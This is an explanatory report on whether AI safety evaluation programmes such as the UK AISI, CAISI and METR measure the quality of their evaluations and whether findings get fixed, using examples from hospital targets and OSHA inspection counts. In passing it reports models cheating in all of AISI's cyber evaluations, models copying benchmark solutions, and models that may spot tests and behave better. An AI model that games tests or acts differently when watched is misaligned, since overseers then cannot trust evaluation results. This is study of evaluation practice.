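# Do AI safety evaluation programmes track the quality of their evaluations and whether findings are acted on?

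## What evaluation programmes do and what they publish about themselves

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, the software system around it, or its safeguards, used to gather evidence about a capability, behaviour or risk. In the simplest kind, testers give a language model a set of questions, score the answers, and compare the score with that of human experts or earlier models. Governments, the companies that build the models (developers) and a few outside organisations run these tests, mostly on the most advanced models, called frontier models. They look for dangers such as help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that escape human control.

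NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some evaluations measure what a model can do, some look for bad behaviour such as lying, and some examine a company's safety procedures. If a model proves very good at hacking, its developer might make it refuse certain requests from the general public. If it does things nobody asked it to do, the developer might disclose this or postpone the release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that leads up to the release decision.

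The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes six testing methods in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public overview of two years of its testing. Some tests are question sets and hacking puzzles that software can grade. In long-form tasks, the model writes something open-ended, such as step-by-step instructions for a chemistry experiment. Agent tasks put the model in a simulated environment, such as a mock computer network, where it has to act over many steps. In red-teaming, human experts attack the model's safeguards, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer wants it to refuse. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Human-impact studies measure the model's effects on its users, such as emotional dependence.

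A finding is a specific conclusion of an evaluation. An adverse finding reports a possible hazard. In one AISI study, for example, non-experts who used frontier models to write laboratory protocols for viral recovery had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Other findings are reassuring. AISI reported in the same overview that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or deliberately underperforming in tests.

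An audit is different from an evaluation, though the two terms are often used together. An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, and may use evaluations as part of the evidence. Evaluating a model requires access to it but no such standard. NPR reports that in September 2026 executives of six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which leaves open which of the two roles the outsider would have.

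### Who runs evaluations

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It has over 100 technical staff and £240 million of the department's four-year research budget, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026).

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but most of its public record uses the older name. CAISI has agreements with developers that let it test models before release, and developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none so that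 testers can see the model's underlying capabilities. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Slides that NIST presented in June 2026 show a plan to raise the budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent independent nonprofit that tests how far models can work autonomously. METR says it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. SecureBio, another independent nonprofit, specialises in biology. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

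Developers also test their own models. When they release one, they often publish a "system card", a document with some of the evaluation results but often little detail on how testers reached them. Outside evaluators told NPR that there is no standard for what their reports must include.

### From a completed test to a lower risk

The public presumably wants AI safety tests to reduce danger. Completing a test is only the start, and six things have to happen for it to have that effect.

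1. Somebody runs the evaluation.
2. The evaluation is sound. Its design, execution and evidence support the conclusion that the evaluators draw from it.
3. The evaluators report the finding to someone who can act on it.
4. The developer or a government responds. A response (or "uptake") can be anything from an acknowledgement to a changed model, safeguard, decision or rule.
5. Someone other than the party who made the fix retests it and finds that it works. Only then does it count as a verified fix.
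6. The risk in the world goes down.

The chain can break at any of these points. A test can run as planned and still give misleading results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to be sure results apply beyond the specific settings of the test. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better, which increasingly worries evaluators. A developer can read a finding and do nothing, or block the exact prompt that the testers sent while a reworded version still gets through, which is why step 5 calls for a retest by somebody else. Even a fix that passes its retest may not reduce the risk if attackers have another route or if the developer's next model ships without the fix.

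Some invented numbers show how much a single count can hide. Suppose a programme runs 40 evaluations in a year, and 25 of them meet a written quality standard. Between them the 40 evaluations produce 50 adverse findings (one test can turn up several problems). Developers respond to 20 of the findings, and retests confirm 8 fixes. Then:

- share of evaluations that meet the standard: 25 / 40 = 62.5%
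- response rate: 20 / 50 = 40%
- verified-fix rate: 8 / 50 = 16%

The fix rate depends heavily on the denominator. Eight fixes out of 50 findings is 16%. Eight out of the 20 findings that received a response is 40%, but that figure is higher only because it leaves out the 30 findings that nobody answered. Dividing the eight fixes by the 40 evaluations would be an even worse measure, since developers fix problems rather than evaluations.

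The totals also don't show how many of the 50 findings came from the 15 evaluations that fell short of the standard. If findings and fixes were spread evenly over all 40 evaluations, about 19 findings would rest on weak evidence, and 5 of the 8 verified fixes would address findings from evaluations that met the standard. But the actual number of such fixes could be anywhere from zero to eight. To determine it, the programme would need a record linking each finding to its evaluation, response and retest.

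A response rate means little without some measure of evaluation quality, because even perfect records of that kind would omit the hazards that a weak evaluation failed to detect. A missed hazard produces no finding, so it is not counted among the 50 and does not lower the rate. A programme with poor tests and cooperative developers could therefore report that nearly all its findings were acted on, even if those findings concerned the wrong problems.

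If the programme's only public statement is that it has completed 40 evaluations, readers cannot work out any of the other numbers.

### What the programmes count

Real programmes mostly publish the first number, or something close to it.

AISI's early accounts of itself were about growth. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) described how the department had gone from one AI researcher in June 2023 to an AISI team of more than 30 technical researchers. It also listed new partnerships, a new office in San Francisco and three "products", one of which was a round of tests on publicly available models. This focus seems reasonable for an organisation less than a year old. The report also stated that even basic jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards on the models tested, but it did not say what the developers did about this.

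By the end of 2025, AISI was reporting counts of its output instead of its staff. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that the institute had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models. He also cited 62,000 vulnerabilities found in a red-teaming exercise on AI agents with Grey Swan, an AI security company, and "dozens" more found in work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic.

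The figure of 62,000 vulnerabilities is hard to interpret because Beaumont does not define a vulnerability. If a single weakness lets through a thousand attacks that differ only in wording, it might count once or a thousand times, and one repair might close all of them. He also does not say how severe the vulnerabilities were or how many have since been fixed. The figure is useful evidence that AI agents were easy to attack, but it is almost useless as a measure of AISI's effect on safety, because a larger number could mean better testers, less secure agents or more attempts.

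No later total for AISI has appeared. DSIT's annual report, published in July 2026, repeats the phrase "more than 30" that Beaumont had used seven months earlier, so even the activity count is apparently not updated very often. AISI continued its work in between, and the work it lists includes a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

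NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This figure can't be compared directly with AISI's 30, which is a number of models, because one model can go through several evaluations.

METR publishes a list of its model evaluation reports rather than a total. The list has 15 reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers and three, on the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company involvement. It also lists two broader risk assessments from 2026. The list is more useful to outsiders than a total would be because they can read each report and judge the work, which they can't do with CAISI's tests of unreleased models.

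A count of evaluations also doesn't show how thorough each one was. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, SecureBio agreed to an evaluation period of five business days but got four, according to a disclosure quoted by NPR. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and said so openly.

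### Whether anyone tracks quality or follow-through

DSIT's annual report lists 12 key indicators for the department, none of which covers the quality of AISI's evaluations or what happened to its findings. Some indicators have targets, such as gigabit broadband, which reached 86% of premises in July 2025 against a goal of 85% by the end of the year. AISI's work comes under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only indicator is the percentage of adults who say they have met potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the previous four weeks (66% in mid-2025). The achievement DSIT credits to AISI under this outcome is the publication of the Trends Report.

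This is limited evidence. DSIT takes its indicators from official statistics and other public sources, and they describe the state of the country, so a count of AISI's verified fixes would not fit among them. DSIT also did not publish its delivery plan for the year, and AISI may well have unpublished internal measures.

The table gives what is public.

| Programme | Activity counts | Measure of evaluation quality | Response rate | Verified fixes |
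|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | More than 30 models (December 2025, repeated July 2026); 62,000 vulnerabilities in one exercise | None found | None found | None found |
| CAISI (US) | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) | None found in its announcements | None found in its announcements | None found in its announcements |
| METR | 15 model evaluation reports (March 2023 to September 2026); two risk assessment exercises in 2026 | None found on its evaluations page | None found on its evaluations page | None found on its evaluations page |

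Not checked: the European Union's AI Office, other national institutes, and developers' own system cards.

Programmes may care about evaluation quality even where their columns are empty, and AISI in particular has published a fair amount on how to test well. Beaumont mentions statistical models of how reliable graders are, close reading of transcripts to see how an agent reached its answer, and work on the robustness of existing benchmarks (standard test sets). For the Trends Report, AISI generally ran each task ten times per model and showed error bars where it could. Its graders also rated AI-written biology protocols from 1 to 10, where anything below 5 lacks an essential component. To check the construct validity of these ratings (how well they measure what they claim to measure), AISI had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. AISI adds that its results may generally underestimate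 the upper limit of what models can do.

In a July 2026 post, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A programme that takes quality seriously publishes findings like this. The finding also shows why the number of evaluations is a poor guide to how much anyone has learned, because that number would be the same if no model had cheated.

AISI has not published a running figure, such as the share of each year's evaluations that met a stated standard. It already has a rule of sorts, ten repetitions per task, and could report how many of its evaluations followed it. That would be a narrow measure, since repeating a badly designed test doesn't fix the design.

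Public statements about fixes give no numbers. Beaumont writes that AISI "helped fix critical vulnerabilities". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that companies and AISI use its findings to strengthen safeguards together. NIST says that CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements". These statements have some basis, since particular flaws were fixed after AISI and CAISI tests. But nobody has published the number of findings that developers received, so a handful of fixes is compatible with almost any response rate.

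The Trends Report comes closest to reporting an outcome. For certain categories of malicious request, AISI found that jailbreaking the later of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort. This suggests that safeguards have improved, but a comparison of two different models can't show whether the improvement came from AISI's findings, the developer's own work or both. AISI also reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It must therefore hold many adverse findings, but the report doesn't give the number that developers have fixed.

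### Why so little is public

The most obvious reason for not publishing details is the risk of misuse. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks so that nobody can use them as instructions, and attackers could use a description of a jailbreak that still works.

Secrecy also protects the tests. The company Scale AI built DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark, with CAISI and kept the data private. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that models overfit to widely circulated tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the underlying skill. A programme that published all its questions would soon have to write new ones.

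National security also restricts publication. CAISI's agreements allow for tests in classified environments, and in 2026 the US government made more of the work secret. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while a new executive order took effect. They also told it to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI, apparently the one that gave the figure of 40 evaluations. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader. The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

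Finally, outside evaluators need developers' goodwill, because developers can limit their access or go without the evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power. Evaluators therefore have little reason to publish a figure that makes a developer look negligent.

Preventing misuse and protecting test questions are good reasons to withhold the contents of tests and findings, but much weaker reasons to withhold totals. A line such as "50 adverse findings, 20 responses, 8 verified fixes" would not help an attacker, and AISI has already said publicly that every system it tested had vulnerabilities. Publishing totals would be commercially awkward because only a few companies build frontier models, so a low response rate would lead people to guess which company had ignored which findings. A programme could reduce this speculation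 by combining all developers into one annual figure and publishing it late enough for fixes to be in place.

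## Why counting evaluations can weaken rigour and follow-through

A total such as "40 evaluations" is harmless as a description of last year's work, but it becomes a problem when someone such as a minister defending a budget or a director writing an annual review wants next year's total to be higher.

A hypothetical programme opens its annual review with the number of evaluations it completed. Nobody has set a quota, but staff know the director will quote that number. A question set that software grades in a few days adds as much to the total as a study with human participants that takes months. Testing an open-weight model straight away counts the same as testing an unreleased one after weeks of negotiating access. The total doesn't rise when staff spend more time on reading transcripts, repeating runs or elicitation (the prompting, tools and effort used to bring out the most a model can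 do), or when they press a developer for a reply. Staff can raise it without doing any more testing, by splitting one project into three "evaluations" or counting a rerun on a slightly updated model as new. Outsiders see the total rise every year but can't tell from it that the typical evaluation has got worse.

None of this requires dishonesty. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, described a version of this problem in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy. If a central bank tries to control one measure of money, financial firms can invent assets that fall outside it, and the measure stops predicting what it used to predict. In an account reposted as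 *Goodharts law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, so it should be treated as a rule of thumb rather than a theorem.

Campbell's law is more pessimistic. In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about how to evaluate social programmes, claimed that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and that the indicator will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was an employment office that rated staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to quick and ineffective interviews. Another was a school experiment in Texarkana, where contractors paid for higher test scores taught pupils the answers to the test.

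Goodhart's law describes how the number becomes uninformative, while Campbell's law also covers the work getting worse. Worse work is the more serious problem for an AI evaluation programme because it causes testers to miss hazards.

### When effort leaves the unmeasured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a precise condition for this kind of damage. In its model, an employer hires a worker who has two tasks and chooses how much effort to put into each, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). Both tasks benefit the employer, who can measure only the first, and only with some error. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. In one of the paper's examples, the worker is a teacher. Test scores measure how well pupils have learned basic skills, but not whether they have learned to think.

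The effect of a higher bonus depends on C₁₂, which is how much an extra unit of effort on one task adds to the burden of further effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and a higher bonus pulls effort out of the unmeasured task. As long as the worker still does some of both, each extra unit of effort on the measured task removes C₁₂/C₂₂ units from the unmeasured one, where C₂₂ is how much an extra unit of effort on the unmeasured task adds to the burden of doing more of it. If C₁₂ is zero, effort on the unmeasured task doesn't change. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and a higher bonus increases effort on both.

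The best bonus for the employer is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer, C₁₁ is the counterpart of C₂₂ for the measured task, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the size of the measurement error. The most important part is the numerator, which is the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the unmeasured one. With B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.6, the numerator is −0.2, so the employer would do better to penalise the measured task than to reward it, even though it is valuable.

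In the most extreme case, the worker minds only the total effort, not how it is split between the tasks. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then drives effort on the unmeasured task to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus, assuming people willingly do a certain amount of work anyway. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the employer asks.

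An evaluation programme with a fixed number of staff looks fairly close to that extreme. It counts completed evaluations but doesn't measure rigour or follow-through, and a day spent rereading transcripts is a day not spent on the next model. Two things weaken the prediction. Most evaluators presumably care about getting the right answer, so they would do some careful work whatever the director counts. Software that a team builds to test one model thoroughly can also make the next test better and less work to run. Where this saves enough work, pressure to run more evaluations could even raise quality.

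Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other those that are hard to measure, and use strong incentives only for the first worker. An AI institute could apply this remedy by having one team screen many models and report a total, while a separate team investigates a few models in depth without a target number to reach.

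### What 100 staff-days can buy

Suppose there are 20 models, each with exactly one serious flaw, and a programme has 100 staff-days to test them. It can run 20 shallow evaluations or 4 thorough ones. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Shallow | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 20 | 4 |
| Staff-days per evaluation | 5 | 25 |
| Chance of finding the flaw | 10% | 70% |
| Expected flaws found | 2.0 | 2.8 |
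| Expected flaws missed in tested models | 18.0 | 1.2 |
| Models left untested | 0 | 16 |

The thorough option finds 40% more flaws than the shallow option, even though it produces a fifth as many evaluations. The shallow option also produces about 18 clean results that are all wrong, which may be worse than no results if a developer treats them as a reason to release.

The drawback of the thorough option is that it leaves 16 models untested. Suppose one of the 20 models is far more dangerous than the rest and the programme doesn't know which. The shallow option has a 10% chance of finding that model's flaw, and the thorough option's chance is only slightly higher, at 14% (4/20 × 70%). The thorough option's chance rises to 70% if the programme correctly guesses which models are most dangerous, but falls to zero if it guesses wrong.

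The comparison also relies on one long evaluation being much better than several short ones. If testers ran five independent shallow evaluations on the same model, they would find its flaw with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Doing this for four models would find 1.6 flaws on average, fewer than the 2.0 from testing all 20 models once. Broad, shallow testing is better for flaws that take an afternoon to find. Thorough testing finds more flaws only if 25 consecutive days let testers do things they can't do in five, such as building the tools a model needs for a long hacking task.

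Time for follow-through comes out of the same 100 days. If the programme runs shallow evaluations and spends five days retesting each of two fixes, its total drops from 20 evaluations to 18. The retests may be the most useful work of the year, but in the annual review they look like a fall in output.

### Hospital targets and rituals of checking

The English health service provides well-known evidence of this. In the early 2000s the government gave hospitals and ambulance services star ratings that depended heavily on waiting-time targets, and managers could lose their jobs over a bad rating. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* and found that reported performance had improved greatly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004.

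Bevan and Hood also gathered evidence of gaming. Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside the hospital until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering the department. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that about a third of them had "corrected" their response times to get under the limit. Nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients.

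The case closest to AI evaluation is Bristol Eye Hospital. It met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost vision because their follow-up appointments were delayed.

Bevan and Hood argued that nobody could tell how much of the improvement was real, because the government had not done enough to audit the data. It therefore seems wrong to say that the targets simply failed. Many patients probably got treatment sooner, while others got worse care that did not appear in the figures.

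Checking can also lose its value without anyone falsifying a record. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that Britain had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and many other organisations without much evidence that it worked. Auditors often could not judge the underlying work directly, so they checked whether the organisation had systems for controlling it and kept the right records. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. In some, the paperwork became separate from the real work, so the audit changed very little, while in others, staff reshaped the real work to suit the audit. Either way, the audits reassured the public, and when a scandal broke, the usual response was to demand more of them.

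Power calls these "rituals of verification". The equivalent in AI would be an auditor confirming that a developer ran evaluations before release without asking whether they could have detected the danger. Power's argument is an interpretation of many cases, so it can't show how often audits turn into rituals.

### How OSHA stopped treating all inspections as equal

The US workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), has tried to fix an inspection count that was distorting its work. In *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System*, acting enforcement director Kapust (2019) admitted that using completed inspections as a main metric had "created an unintended incentive to complete less demanding inspections". This happened even though, according to a 2015 statement by the head of OSHA carried in ISHN's *OSHA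 to change the way it plans inspections*, the agency had never set quotas.

OSHA's history shows how misleading an inspection total can be. According to the US Department of Labor, OSHA cut its enforcement staff in the early 1980s, introduced inspections that only reviewed records, and shifted towards smaller workplaces. The number of inspections rose while violations and penalties fell. Later in the decade, OSHA abolished the records-only inspections and the pattern reversed. A count target may not have caused any of this, since OSHA had a general policy of cooperating with employers at the time. But anyone who judged the agency by its number of inspections would have thought enforcement was getting stronger when OSHA was finding fewer violations.

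In 2015 OSHA began to weight its inspections, announcing that a routine inspection would count as one "enforcement unit" and a complex one as up to nine (OSHA, 2015; the statement in ISHN gives the maximum as eight). Inspections of plants with hazardous chemical processes counted as seven units, and workplace-violence inspections as three.

OSHA (2019), a paper that accompanied Kapust's memo, explains the calculation. For each type of inspection, OSHA divided the average duration by the overall average of 36 days, divided the average staff time by the overall average of 27.8 hours, and took the mean of the two ratios. A type with twice the average duration and three times the average staff time would get (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 units.

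This rewarded effort regardless of its value, so in the 2019 revision OSHA multiplied each weight by a factor for priority and impact:

| Type of inspection | Weight for time and effort | Priority factor | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and other "significant" cases | 5.5 | 1.27 | 7 |
| Deaths, catastrophes and hazardous chemical processes | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Planned inspections for leading causes of death, such as falls | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
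| Other priority hazards, such as heat and workplace violence | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The priority factor is also the number of units an office earns for the effort of an average inspection. An office that cared only about its score would therefore do as many fall inspections as it could, because they take half the usual effort and earn three units. That may be what OSHA wants, since falls kill many workers. But the revision still gives offices a reason to prefer quick inspections, although the agency has now chosen which ones. *Workplace Safety & Health Enforcement Falls to Lowest Levels in Decades*, from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers, argues that the new weights inflate OSHA's figures and hide a decline in complex investigations. The 32,023 inspections of fiscal year 2018 count as 38,760 units under the old weights and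 61,197 under the new ones, a 58% increase for the same work. OSHA acknowledged that units from the two systems were not comparable and planned to run both side by side for a while.

There is no good evidence that weighting improved the mix of inspections. Under the 2015 weights, the share of inspections that earned extra units fell from 13.8% in fiscal year 2016 to 11.8% in 2018. NELP reports that inspections for heat hazards fell by almost half over the same period, and those for ergonomic hazards by two-thirds. It also reports that significant cases fell from 131 to 66. OSHA's own figures for those cases are higher but also fell by about half, from 161 to 81.

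These declines don't prove that weighting failed either. A new administration took office in 2017, and by NELP's count the number of inspectors fell from 952 in 2016 to 870 in March 2019. Complex inspections might have fallen even further without the weights.

OSHA changed the system again in fiscal year 2025, when it adopted an Enforcement Impact Index, which gives weight to inspections that use significant resources, target specific hazards or serve the agency's priority goals. OSHA also applied the index to earlier years, and the totals work out to about 2.5 points per inspection in 2022 and about 2.6 in 2024. The first figure in OSHA's enforcement summary for 2025 is still the number of inspections, 30,273.

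An AI programme could borrow the idea. In the staff-days example, a weight based only on time would give each thorough evaluation five units, so both options would score 20 and the score would give no reason to prefer shallow work. To reflect the additional flaws that thorough evaluations find, the programme would need a further factor of 1.4, which it could calculate only if it knew the detection rates. The weighted count would still measure activity. OSHA gives units for completed inspections and none for citations. This avoids rewarding inspectors for writing unnecessary citations, but it also means the units don't show how many hazards employers removed.

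### The case for counting

Counts do have advantages, and even Kapust wrote that the old inspection metric had "served a useful purpose". They show coverage. If 20 companies release frontier models in a year and a programme has tested three of them, the public should know that, however good the three evaluations were. Coverage is particularly valuable when inspections themselves do some good. NELP cites research finding that injury rates at inspected workplaces stay lower for several years afterwards, so the number of inspections is a reasonable, if rough, guide to their benefit. No comparable research shows that testing an AI model makes it safer.

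Evaluation counts are also easy to check. An outsider can confirm the total from a list of published reports in minutes, whereas judging the quality of one technical evaluation takes an expert and a lot of time. Quality scores can be gamed too, particularly if the programme grades itself.

A young programme may have little to report except how many evaluations it has run. In its first year or two it has to hire people, get access to models and show that it can complete a test, and it can't have a meaningful rate of verified fixes until developers have had time to fix something. Counts become less informative once the programme is established, but they are still needed as denominators for any useful rate.

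### Whether AI programmes have drifted

There is direct evidence from health care and workplace safety that counts or targets changed behaviour for the worse, but none from AI evaluation programmes. AISI and CAISI publish totals, but AISI has no public target for its total. A programme preoccupied with its count would presumably update it more often than AISI does, and would be unlikely to publicise cheating by models in its own tests, as AISI did.

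So the danger in AI is inferred from other fields, and how far it applies depends on the incentives. English hospital managers could lose their jobs over missed targets, whereas an AI institute that mentions a total in its annual review is under much weaker pressure. The risk would grow if a government tied the institute's budget to the number of evaluations, or if a law let developers satisfy a safety requirement just by completing an evaluation. The first sign of weakening rigour would probably be a fall in staff-days per evaluation while the number of evaluations rose.

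### Do evaluations reassure people too much?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction object to evaluation programmes, however well the programmes measure themselves. If experts seriously disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, they argue, its developers should have to prove that it is safe before continuing. Under evaluation regimes, developers instead carry on by default, and outsiders who depend on them for access have to prove that a particular model is dangerous. The public hears that independent experts are testing the models, and pressure for binding rules fades.

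Publishing only a count makes this worse because it omits the evaluations' limits. AISI has said that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not declare any system "safe", but most people who read only "more than 40 evaluations" will think they are protected.

The best reply is that the burden of proof was already on the public, not put there by evaluators, because in most places developers could release models without proving anything. If every outside evaluator closed, the burden would remain there, and people who wanted stricter rules would have less evidence to show legislators. A law that made developers prove safety would also need tests that can prove it and people who know how to run them. The United States shifted the burden in this way for medicines, requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety from 1938 and of effectiveness from 1962. It did so after public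 disasters and had an existing agency to build on.

This seems right about who created the burden, but evaluations could still weaken the pressure for stricter rules. Whether they do depends on how politicians and the public react to the results, which neither side of the argument has measured. That reaction probably depends on what the evaluators publish. AISI's statement that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested is hard to read as reassurance, so the objection is much stronger against a programme that announces totals and keeps its findings secret.

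## How to measure the quality of a single evaluation

An evaluation turns test results into a conclusion about risk, and it can fail in any of seven parts: the claim, the tasks, the elicitation, the test set-up, the scoring, the statistics and the inference to the real world. The table lists typical failures for each part and measurements that would reveal them.

| Part | What can go wrong | What would reveal it |
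|---|---|---|
| Claim | Evaluators never define the ability or behaviour they are testing for | A written definition that predates the test |
| Tasks | Some tasks are impossible or ambiguous, or the model saw the answers in training | Expert checks of a random sample; scores on new, private tasks |
| Elicitation | The model gets poor instructions or too few attempts | Scores at several budgets |
| Test set-up | The software around the model hides its abilities, or safeguards make it refuse | A second run with different software; a count of refusals |
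| Scoring | Graders make mistakes or give credit for cheating | Agreement with human experts; a review of transcripts |
| Statistics | The result is partly luck | A confidence interval that allows for related tasks |
| Inference | Test results don't carry over to the real world | Studies of people using the model; comparisons with real outcomes |

### Defining what the test measures

Evaluators first need to decide what claim an evaluation should support, because a design that suits one claim can be useless for another. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand a certain attack, and that one model outperforms another under equivalent conditions. Giving every model the same basic tools makes for a fair comparison, but it may hide what a model could do with better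 tools.

Even when a claim is precise, the evaluation's tasks need to measure what it describes, a property called construct validity. Suppose a programme wants to know whether a model could help an amateur produce a pathogen, and gives the model a multiple-choice biology exam. A high score shows that the model knows biology, but not that it can teach an amateur a laboratory technique or work out why an experiment failed. The exam may therefore have low construct validity for this claim, even if it tests biology knowledge very well.

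*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The Network advises evaluators to write down what they are measuring and what they are leaving out, and to test each skill separately. It also warns that evaluators who decide to grade by machine can be drawn towards testing whatever a machine can easily score.

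Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well published benchmarks handle construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522, and 29 experts narrowed those to 445. The experts then answered the same questions about each benchmark, such as how its creators defined what they were measuring, where they got the tasks and how they compared models.

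Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) defined what they measured, but 47.8% of these used a contested definition, as often happens with terms like "harmlessness". About 41% of all the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) therefore had a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is still much better than none, because readers can see what a score refers to. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Evidence of construct validity was available for 53.4%, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

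The review has measurement problems of its own. Most papers had only one primary reviewer, and when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Many tests that companies and governments build for themselves don't appear in conference papers, so the review's figures don't describe AISI's or CAISI's private evaluations. The figures are more relevant to outside evaluators who use public benchmarks, which the Network expects most of them to start with.

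### Broken tasks

A benchmark can be clearly defined and still contain tasks that don't work. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks from the history of real software projects, and a model has to write code that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it in February as a replacement for an older benchmark, but OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation by July.

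In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then checked the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, which is between the two results. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not run these checks on the tasks that passed the filter.

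The flaws both lower and raise scores. Some tests reject working code because it lacks details the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check so little that unfinished code passes. Dividing a score by 0.7 would therefore not correct for the flaws.

The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and so could memorised or copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

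OpenAI has an interest in how people read these scores, since its own models are scored on the benchmark. But two separate reviews found a serious problem, and the figure from either review is far too high for a test that companies use in safety decisions. An evaluation programme could run the same check on its own tasks and publish the share that failed without revealing the tasks.

### Why weak elicitation gives a lower bound

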